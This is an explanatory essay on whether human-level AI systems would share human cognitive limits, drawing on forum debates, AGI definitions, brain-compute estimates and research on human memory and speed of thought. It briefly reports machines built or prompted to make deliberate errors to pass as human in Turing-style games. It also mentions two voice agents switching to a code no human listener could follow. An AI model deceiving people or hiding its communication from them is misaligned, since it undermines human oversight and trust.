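# Do Human-Level AI Systems Share Human Cognitive Limits?

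## What is a human-level AI system, and what is disputed about it?

A human-level AI system is one that matches people at cognitive tasks such as reasoning, remembering, learning, planning and using language. The dispute is over whether such a system would also share human cognitive limits, which are bounds on what people can hold in memory, compute, learn or communicate, and the systematic errors that follow from those bounds. According to the shared-limits view, a machine that matched people would have to repeat most of the brain's computation, and would therefore have much the same limits. According to the different-profile view, its strengths and weaknesses would be unlike a human's, and it could be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

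In November 2011, in the comments on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Logos01 raised the prospect of trillions of artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems that can attempt about as wide a range of tasks as people can), each roughly equivalent to a human. Another commenter, faul_sname, replied that even one such system would almost certainly far exceed people in some domains. faul_sname wrote that most possible human-level AIs would have different strengths and weaknesses from humans, and should be far better than people wherever specialised programs already were, as in mathematics, chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

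Logos01 disagreed, arguing that a human-equivalent AI would quite likely have to replicate all the computation that goes on in a human, and that nothing guaranteed it better access to calculators or storage than a person has. A program does not gain the abilities of every other program on the same computer, so a word processor, for example, cannot beat video games.

In reply, faul_sname argued that a calculator makes a person far better at arithmetic and a notebook helps a person remember more, which shows how bad unaided people are at both. A whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would, could do at least as well as a person sitting at a computer. The person has to turn thoughts into code, type it, and read the result off a screen, so a system that could skip the typing and reading would be faster. Logos01 answered that some translation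 between formats would remain, that people do not form sentences much faster than they speak them, and that early systems would probably be slow and barely adequate. These objections are reasons to expect a small gain at first, but they don't rule out a gain.

The exchange ended with a disagreement about what "human-level" means. Logos01 thought it nearly tautological that a human-equivalent AI is no more likely than a human to be good at any given function. faul_sname thought this was true only if "human-level" meant roughly equal ability in all domains, in which case the term would cover humans, possibly brain emulations, and a tiny fraction of other possible AIs. They also disagreed on the factual question of how much of the brain's computation a system needs to match a human.

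### Three meanings of "human-level"

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes several meanings of "human-level". Under the strictest, a machine must be at least as good as a human at every mental skill. Because these skills are diverse, AI Impacts expects the first machine to meet this standard to be much better than a human at many of them, so it may look more "very super-human" than "human-level".

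In a looser sense, a human-level system is one that is "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents but without some skills that people have. The simplest precise definition is that the system equals people on average. AI Impacts notes that writers seldom use the competitive sense because it is hard to define meaningfully.

AI systems can also be compared with humans by value or cost. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman. But a machine can be worth as much as a person without having the traits that make human-level AI interesting, such as agency or the capacity to shape the future. When cost is considered, "human-level" can mean doing what a human does at any price, or doing it at a human's price. In the 2011 thread, faul_sname estimated that the hardware for one brain emulation would cost a little under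 $70 million, using a low estimate of the brain's computing power (38 million gigaflops) and a price of $1.80 per gigaflop. Such a machine would have human-level ability but be too expensive to replace an office worker. AI Impacts considers the any-price sense relevant to whether a system might seize resources or cause destruction, and the human-price sense relevant to labour markets and economic growth.

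Some definitions combine these. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys that AI Impacts describes, experts answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

A hypothetical example shows how much the meanings of "human-level" can differ. An AI system has scores for arithmetic, reading and long-term planning, each measured in standard deviations from the human mean. (On a normal distribution, a score of +3 is higher than all but about one person in 740, and +6 is higher than all but about one in a billion.) The system starts out strong in arithmetic and weak in planning, and then all three scores rise by equal amounts.

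| Meaning of "human-level" that the system has just reached | Arithmetic | Reading | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in value, to an employer who pays only for arithmetic | 0 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Equal on average | +3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| At least as good on every skill | +6 | +3 | 0 | +3 |

At (+3, 0, −3), the system is average overall but plans worse than nearly everyone. By the time its planning is average, it is at (+6, +3, 0), and perhaps eight living people could match its arithmetic. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, similarly predicts that by the time AI matches people on its weakest tasks, it will probably be far better than them at several important ones.

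The size of the surplus depends on the assumption that all skills rise equally. If developers improved only planning, the system would match people on every skill at (+3, 0, 0), with a much smaller surplus. If arithmetic rose faster than planning, the surplus would be larger. The definitions don't determine which of these is realistic. A system with a human-shaped profile that rose evenly would reach (0, 0, 0) and satisfy all three meanings at once, so the choice of meaning matters only to the extent that the different-profile view is right.

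### Averages, profiles and baselines

Averaging has its own problem, since the result depends on how each ability is weighted. The system at (+3, 0, −3) scores +0.75 if arithmetic counts twice and −0.75 if planning does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a general version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that one could weight all kinds of cognitive tasks and compute a single figure for general intelligence, but another model, about as plausible, would always give a very different figure. They grant that if intelligence did lie on one scale, a system could balance out at the human level with a pattern of abilities unlike ours, but they deny that any non-arbitrary scale exists.

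Others keep the single figure and argue about the formula. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes AGI to be AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, tests for it with the kind of cognitive batteries that psychologists give to people, and reports a score from 0% to 100%. The score is an arithmetic mean across abilities, so a strength can pay for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a system with no long-term memory is not general, whatever its average. The proposed replacement is the generalised mean

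M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where the s are scores on n abilities. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down harder. With scores of 100, 50 and 0 the ordinary average is 50, while the geometric mean, which the formula approaches as p goes to zero, is 0. Lowering p moves the measure from "equal on average" towards "as good on every skill", and someone still has to choose p.

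*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes reporting a capability profile, which lists a system's scores across many skills against human baselines instead of averaging them. The profile covers ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition, and gives the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms on each. A system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in it. Jaggedness is how much the shape of a system's profile differs from the human one, and an index can express it as a number.

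Few people would reach the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, one person in 1,024 would. They are positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but "human-level on every skill" still describes a composite person more than a typical one.

People also disagree about which humans should set the baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a lower bar than the well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI*. In the comments on *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, a post that proposes dropping the term, one reader takes it to mean the level of the median or perhaps the mean person, and another anything from the 10th percentile up.

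The framework's treatment of tools bears directly on the 2011 dispute. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with whatever tools its developers have built in, though they acknowledge that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Under their rule, faul_sname's prediction about arithmetic comes true as soon as a developer attaches a calculator and the system uses it reliably. If the human has a calculator too, the system's remaining advantage is mostly speed. The framework also measures what a system accomplishes and deliberately ignores how. A human-like profile would therefore not prove that a system performs the same computation as the brain, so the shared-limits view needs some argument besides test scores.

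### Turing's arithmetic problem

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine by typed messages and has to tell which is which. He considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. In the game, this would mean that the interrogator could set some arithmetic problems and the machine would be "unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine built for the game would deliberately make mistakes of a kind that would confuse the interrogator.

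One of Turing's sample exchanges looks like an example of this. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct total is 105,721, but Turing does not mention the error.

Turing also saw that the comparison is one-sided. A man who pretended to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, yet nobody concludes from this that men cannot think. Machines might likewise do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection to his test very strong, but he thought it could be set aside if a machine played the game well. His answer supports the test as a sufficient sign of intelligence, but the test still doesn't show how a machine's abilities differ from a person's, since a machine that plays well hides whatever it does better than people.

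### The dispute over current systems

The argument today centres on language models. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It produces text by predicting one token after another. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including those it has just produced. Language models are general systems because one model handles many kinds of task, whereas a narrow system, such as a chess engine, handles one. A reasoning model is a language model with further training, usually by trial and reward, that leads it to write out long intermediate working before it answers. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

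Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's game with large language models. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator had five minutes to question a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. With minimal instructions, the figure was 36%. Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they cited a witness's lack of knowledge. One interrogator, for example, correctly picked the human because the witness had made an error. Jones and Bergen remark that to pass, a model has to feign ignorance of things most people do not know, much like the deliberate mistakes Turing described. The 73% is therefore good evidence that the model can imitate a person, but poor evidence that its mind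 is like a human's.

Whether language models are already human-level depends heavily on the definition, so sources can reach opposite verdicts without contradicting each other. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say that they are, in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. As Erika Johnson summarises their argument for the University of California, general intelligence requires breadth across domains and real depth within them, but not perfection, mastery of every task or a human way of thinking. No person is good at everything either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that the systems of 2025 were not human-level if the definition requires them to match a well-educated adult across the full profile of abilities.

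But part of the disagreement is about evidence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues in Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that benchmarks test specific capabilities under controlled conditions, so a system can succeed on them without having general intelligence. It also rejects definitions that replace a cognitive standard with an economic one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the fullest recent statement of the different-profile view. They argue that AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and prone to surprising errors even where it is strong. Their main reason is that its architecture, environment and goals differ so much from ours that it should succeed and fail at different tasks. They list human weaknesses that machines need not have, such as a very small working memory (the short-term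 store for information a mind is working on), slow reading and arithmetic, and the quick loss of unused knowledge. The argument is persuasive for systems that get their results by unfamiliar means, but it does not by itself rebut Logos01's claim that a machine that really matched people could not use such means.

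## Why do humans have the cognitive limits they have?

Some human limits come from the speed and wiring of the brain, and others from the length of a life, the separation of one mind from another, or the tasks that human ancestors had to do well. Whether a machine would share a limit depends largely on where the limit comes from.

### Limited time, computation and communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that three limitations shape the problems humans have to solve. People have limited time, because they can only learn from the experience of one lifetime. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths finds that a good solution under these constraints looks a lot like human intelligence.

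Limited time favours fast learning. To survive, people had to learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from few examples, and even a long life gives a person less than a million hours to learn everything. Learning from so little data requires good inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied many of these, much as developers train a model on a large data set before adapting it to a task. Lifespan also affects when people should explore, because new information is more useful to someone with many years left to apply it. This may partly explain why humans have a childhood.

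Developers of AI systems can usually get more data by paying for it. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, was trained on over 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk nonstop for about 5,000 years to say that many words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of how language affects human minds and AI models, reports that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20.

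Word counts don't include what children take in through their senses, though. Xie and Alanwar also cite an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times the text in the largest training sets. By that measure children have plenty of data. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that very little of such input changes the brain. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and saw only about 40 of the 180 degrees of possible orientations. A kitten that learned this limited range perfectly would have gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But the calculation covers only one simple statistic, and a child who learns to recognise faces and objects presumably takes in much more. The case for limited data is therefore stronger for language than for vision.

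Limited computation favours breaking problems into parts, as people do with the Rubik's cube. Computers have found a shortest solution from every position, never longer than 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure and fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves, but they go through subgoals, such as finishing one side first, and can be explained in a short booklet. Griffiths infers that subgoals are a consequence of limited computation and not a necessary part of intelligence, since a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the end.

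Griffiths argues that limited communication gave rise to teaching, language, and the institutions that let knowledge accumulate over generations. Machines can do without much of this, because one robot can receive a copy of what another learned, even if the other has been destroyed. Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents established that both were AIs, then switched from English to a modem-like sound code that no human listener could follow. They distinguish two facts about human communication. People need a shared code because their minds are separate, and the code carries little information per second because human thought is slow. A model that talks to people is constrained by the separation of minds but not by the slowness of human thought.

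The three limitations apply to all vertebrates, as Griffiths acknowledges, so they cannot alone explain how people differ from dogs. They also don't predict how large any limit should be.

### How few items and how few bits

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven chunks, the figure Xie and Alanwar give. A chunk is whatever a person treats as one unit, such as a letter, a word or, for a chess master, a familiar group of pieces, so experts can hold far more information in the same number of chunks. Later estimates are lower, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 review put the number nearer four when people cannot rehearse or regroup the items. A similar limit shows up in perception. People who have to identify a stimulus without another to compare it with convey about 2.5 bits on average, according to *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*.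 That is enough to tell about six categories apart.

The best-known figure for mental speed is Zheng and Meister's estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. They count only the differences that matter to a task. In typing, for example, they ignore how hard each key is struck, because it doesn't change the text. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

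| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The figures that Zheng and Meister collect differ by up to a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is best read as an order of magnitude. They note that the figure for speech is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. A tenfold spread is small compared with the gap they want to explain. The cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times the rate of behaviour. For comparison, a high-definition video stream takes about 5 million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024).

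Slow fingers are not the main cause. In blindfolded cube-solving, competitors split their time about equally between inspecting the cube and turning it, although inspection needs little movement. In the 2011 exchange, faul_sname expected a brain emulation to gain speed by skipping the typing and reading. If thought is about as slow as typing, an emulation running at the brain's own pace would gain little, as Logos01 suspected. Zheng and Meister similarly predict that Elon Musk could communicate with a computer just as fast by telephone as through a brain implant from his company Neuralink.

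The replies mostly dispute what the number covers. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, in a comment that Xie and Alanwar summarise, object that the figure seems to describe only deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they argue occupies most of the nervous system's neurons. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought.

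Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious about how fast people think. Someone turning a cube makes only a few high-level choices a second, while the spinal cord, cerebellum and hands work out the grip and finger movements, which the measure doesn't count separately. The data also come from people using their own bodies, so they don't settle whether people form plans faster than their behaviour shows.

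Slow neurons may explain why a reaction takes a few tenths of a second, but not why billions of neurons working together achieve so little per second. A neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second on average, while the clock of a computer processor ticks billions of times. But each spike carries about 2 bits, so a single neuron can transmit around 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does.

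Zheng and Meister see the fact that people think about one thing at a time as a large part of the puzzle. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex, so a shortage of neurons doesn't obviously explain this limit. This suggests that Griffiths's second limitation may not be the full explanation. The brain certainly has a fixed capacity, but something about its organisation seems to stop people from using that capacity on many thoughts at once.

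Zheng and Meister offer a tentative evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it had no need to make several decisions at once, and human thought may have inherited that design. Memory champions still memorize long lists by imagining a walk and placing the items along the route. The body may also constrain the brain's timing. Jiang notes that mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution while their rhythms have hardly changed, and cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles determine these rhythms, because commands have to reach them within a fixed window. Both ideas are speculative. If either is right, human thought is slow because of the animal bodies it evolved to control, and there would be no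 reason to expect the same slowness in a machine without such a body.

### Errors as a good use of limited time

Limits of memory and speed also produce errors. According to resource rationality, many human errors are the best use of limited time and computation. Griffiths sets out the underlying idea, rational metareasoning. Ordinary decision theory recommends the action a with the highest expected utility. A rational metareasoner also counts the cost of working out which action that is, and so chooses the computation c that maximises

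maxₐ E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c),

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x and E_c is the expectation under the beliefs that computation c produces. More thinking improves the first term and raises the second, so at some point it pays to stop.

Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, applied this reasoning to people's habit of acting as though they had consulted only one or a few samples from their beliefs. A sample is a single imagined possibility, and likelier possibilities come to mind more often. Someone who thinks the left-hand box holds a prize with probability 0.7 may then choose it about 70% of the time, even though always choosing it would win more often. Vul and colleagues asked how many samples would earn the most reward over a long series of decisions if each sample took time. They found that very few samples could be best under reasonable assumptions about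 that time.

In a simple version, each sample favours the right option with probability 0.7, and the person goes with the majority. With three samples, the probability that at least two are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. With five, the majority is right 84% of the time. Acting on the decision takes 1 second, and the rate of correct answers is the accuracy divided by the total time.

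| Samples | Accuracy | Correct answers per second, if a sample takes 1 second | Correct answers per second, if a sample takes 0.001 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 31 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.96 |

When a sample takes as long as the action, taking three samples instead of one doubles the total time and raises accuracy by 8 percentage points, so the person does best to take one sample and be wrong 30% of the time. When the action takes 1 second, three samples beat one once each sample takes less than about 0.064 seconds. If a sample takes a thousandth of a second, the best number is 31. A machine with different sampling and action times therefore has a different optimum. Both agents in the example use the same decision rule, but the faster one makes far fewer errors.

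The best number of samples also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table assumes that a wrong answer only wastes time. If the penalty were twice the reward for a right answer, three samples would be better than one even if each took a second. Resource rationality therefore makes a testable prediction that people should think longer when mistakes carry larger penalties.

A common worry is that the theory is too flexible. Researchers rarely measure independently how much time or effort a mental operation takes, and if they can assume any amount, they can make almost any error look optimal. The theory is more convincing when it predicts how errors change with time pressure or stakes than when it explains an error already known. It also assumes that people draw samples slowly and one at a time, which Zheng and Meister could not explain.

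### Moravec's paradox

The resources needed for thinking vary between skills as well as between minds. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

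Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the human brain extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it slowly and badly. Perception feels effortless because a lot of well-adapted neural machinery handles it unnoticed, while arithmetic feels difficult because the brain has nothing comparable for it. A machine therefore doesn't need to be impressive to beat people at arithmetic. If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the nervous system's neurons, their claim fits Moravec's explanation well, and the figure of 10 bits per second applies to the newer and weaker part of the human mind.

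Moravec's paradox is that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. It is based on striking examples, such as multiplying large numbers and walking over rough ground, rather than on a survey of tasks. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, attract little attention, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks.

Language does not fit the explanation easily. It is recent by evolutionary standards, yet computers could play a decent game of draughts decades before they could hold an ordinary conversation. A defender could say that language draws on older abilities, such as hearing and working out what other animals intend. That may be true, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, since almost any skill that is difficult for machines has some ancient component.

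Progress in machine vision suggests that how a machine acquires a skill matters more than how long ago the skill evolved, and that even an ancient skill can become easy for machines once the training data exist. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories. Zheng and Meister point out that it used 650,000 artificial neurons, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex. They add that a fruit fly manages aerobatics, navigation and courtship with fewer than 200,000. Old skills evidently don't always need a large brain. Evolution took so long because it had to find the right design, and training on many examples can replace some of that search. Moravec's explanation survives in a modified form, in which machines lag wherever nobody can write down the rules and good training data are scarce. Movement in the physical world has often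 met both conditions.

### Which limits would any bounded system face?

Most human cognitive limits exist because people have finite resources, as any system does, but the size of each limit usually comes from biology.

| Human limit | Part tied to biology | Part any bounded system faces |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A span of about four to seven chunks | Some finite store |
| Speed of thought | Slow neurons, and one deliberate line of thought at a time | Some maximum rate of computation |
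| Learning | One lifetime of experience | Some finite amount of data |
| Communication | No copying between brains | Finite bandwidth and delays over distance |
| Errors from shortcuts | The time a person needs for each mental step | A point at which more computation costs more than it gains |
| Weakness at recent skills | The particular history of human evolution | Dependence on whatever design and training the system had |

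The right-hand column shows the limits of Griffiths's remark that subgoals are unnecessary with enough computation. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ positions, few enough to deal with completely using computers and clever mathematics. A pack of cards can be arranged in about 2²²⁶ orders. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need more than 10⁴⁹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. For problems of that size, any physical system that cannot find an exact shortcut has to simplify and will sometimes be wrong, but it need not simplify where people do or make the same mistakes.

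This gives the shared-limits view some support that does not depend on copying the brain's computation. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people where they face the same constraints. His example is an autonomous space probe, which would have to make decisions in unfamiliar surroundings with little power and a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth. He adds that most machines do not face all these constraints together, because engineers can usually design around at least one. A language model in a data centre can draw on outside power, and its developers can copy it and give it far more text than anyone could read. Shortcuts are still useful, though, if its users want an answer within a second.

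## Must a system that matches humans repeat the brain's computation?

The shared-limits view depends on two premises. The necessity premise is that a system can match human performance only by carrying out most of the brain's computation. The inheritance premise is that any system that carries out that computation has the brain's limits. Together they imply that a human-level system has human limits. In 2011 Logos01 argued for the necessity premise and largely assumed the inheritance premise.

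The conclusion follows only if "the brain's computation" means the same thing in both premises. The phrase could mean the problems the brain solves, the method it uses, or the number of operations it performs. The necessity premise is most plausible if the phrase means the problems, but the inheritance premise is most plausible if it means the method.

### Matching the results and matching the method

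In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, meaning which outputs are right for which inputs. The algorithmic level is how the system represents the problem and the steps it takes to solve it. The implementation level is the physical hardware. Many algorithms can usually solve the same problem, and an algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware.

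Multiplying 347 by 286 gives 99,242. A person with pencil and paper works through the digits and may forget a carry. A slide rule adds two lengths and gives about 99,200, because its scale can't be read more precisely. A simple processor that stores results in 16 binary digits can count only to 65,535, so it returns 33,706 unless the program handles the overflow. All three do the same thing at Marr's computational level, but their errors come from their algorithms and hardware. We therefore can't infer much about how a machine will go wrong from evidence that it multiplies about as well as a person.

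Most definitions of "human-level" concern results. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) describes a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average reviewer's. A system could do this without using a reviewer's method or reproducing a reviewer's oversights.

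So the necessity premise has to be a claim about algorithms, and it needs a reason why only the brain's algorithm would work. The premise is false for single tasks, since the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching far more positions than any person could. A defender can answer that many algorithms can do one task, but very few can do everything people do. That may be true, but it needs an argument. Two arguments have been influential, one based on the amount of computing the brain does and one based on the brain's efficiency.

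### How much computing does the brain do?

Carlsmith measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

| Method | Starting point | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
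| Functional | A machine that does the job of one part of the brain, scaled up | 10¹⁴ calculations per second, from the retina |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply and the physical cost of erasing information | At most 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second |
| Communication | Traffic between brain cells, compared with traffic in computers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal each other. If a spike (a neuron's brief electrical pulse) reaches each synapse between 0.1 and 1 times a second, there are 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ such events per second. In a simple model, each event adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. The higher figure of 10¹⁷ allows for more complicated synapses, the process that determines when a neuron fires, and learning.

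Estimates of the brain's computation depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith prefers a lower rate because spikes use a lot of energy. By one estimate he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain consumes. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may mostly detect active cells.

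Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. The figure faul_sname used in 2011, 38 million gigaflops (3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s), is within the mechanistic range, as is the combined output of a few dozen of the $10,000 chips on sale when Carlsmith wrote. If he is right, raw computing speed has not been the main obstacle to human-level AI for some years, although memory or the speed of moving data could still be.

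These estimates do not show that a system must perform this many operations. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer who works out how many bricks would do the work of the steel can learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the smallest number that would be. There is also no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains.

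Two systems can perform the same number of operations without performing the same operations. A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could use them to model every synapse or to try out millions of chess moves, and its weaknesses would depend on which it did. Carlsmith separates the computing needed to perform a task from the computing needed to perform it in a brain-like way. Only the second bears on shared limits, and he sees no obvious way to decide how brain-like a system must be to qualify.

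Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are nearly as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. If so, a system that did everything people do would need about as much computation as a brain. It could still use different algorithms that need a similar amount, though there are fewer alternatives to a near-optimal method.

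### Is the brain too efficient to do without?

Jacob Cannell gives probably the best defence of the necessity premise in his LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency*. He argues that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power. If so, he says, AGI will necessarily become brain-like, because brains "are then simply what economically efficient intelligence looks like in practice". He expects such systems to resemble human emulations and to need something like an upbringing.

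Cannell starts with the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Cannell argues that real components need much more energy, because a signal has to stand out from random thermal noise and travel along wires. He estimates that reliable signalling along the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt, and that its synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so he places it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

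The same reasoning may explain why thought is slow, which the signalling speed of single neurons could not. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. Cannell calculates that an equivalent circuit would need around 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster, and around 10 megawatts to run a million times faster, which would make it hotter than the surface of the sun. On his account, the brain has to run slowly because it uses its energy on a huge memory that is active all at once. This explains the slow components better than the low output of the whole person, since it doesn't explain why so much parallel activity should yield only about 10 bits per second.

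Cannell also argues that the brain's circuits are efficient. People can recognise a complicated scene in 100 milliseconds to a second, and each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only about ten to a hundred sequential steps. He adds that engineers tried many other approaches before arriving at artificial neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and now dominate AI. He takes this as a sign that evolution and engineering converge on the same solutions.

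*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes the physics. Representing a bit reliably takes a lot of energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. The reply puts the theoretical minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally at under 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's estimate for an equivalent synapse is about 6,000.

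Cannell answered that the lower figure leaves out the errors and wiring in any multiplier people could build. He has a point, but the figure for a more realistic design is still lower than his. Carlsmith cites an efficient digital multiplier that erases 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication. At the Landauer limit, this takes about 10 electronvolts before wiring, some 600 times less than Cannell's figure. In the same discussion, Cannell agreed that he should speak of limits "for conventional computation", since computers that recover their energy could eventually do better, though he doubts they will be practical soon.

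*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes Cannell's claim that the brain is on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, meaning that nobody can improve its design in one of these respects without making it worse in another. Even if he is right about conventional computers, the brain would be only one of many designs on the frontier. Another might use a thousand times more power to gain speed, and have quite different strengths.

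One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* observed that birds fly very efficiently per calorie, while an aeroplane burns far more fuel but crosses the Atlantic much faster. A data centre doesn't have to run on food or stay cool inside a skull, as a brain does. Cannell himself estimated that existing chips could run a brain-sized network for about 1 kilowatt per copy, 100 times what the brain uses. But he agreed that the difference hardly matters economically, because human labour costs so much more than the energy a body uses.

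Another commenter pointed out that slow hardware rules out some algorithms. A processor that has only two clock cycles to find the sine of a number must look it up in an enormous table, while one with 200 cycles can calculate it. Similarly, human vision could not have evolved to use 1,000 sequential steps, because at 10 milliseconds a step each glance would take 10 seconds. A computer can take 1,000 simple steps in about a microsecond. Cannell replied that parallel methods generally use less energy once the energy used to fetch data from memory is included. This may be why a brain-like design suits most of the work, but a machine could still add a small, fast serial processor for the rest.

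Another objection draws on Marr's distinction between an algorithm and the hardware that runs it. Cannell expects future chips to keep memory and processing in the same place, as synapses do. One commenter replied that existing AI software could run on such a chip and its programmers would barely notice, so this similarity would not be enough to call the result "brain-like." Efficient hardware constrains the choice of algorithm but does not determine it.

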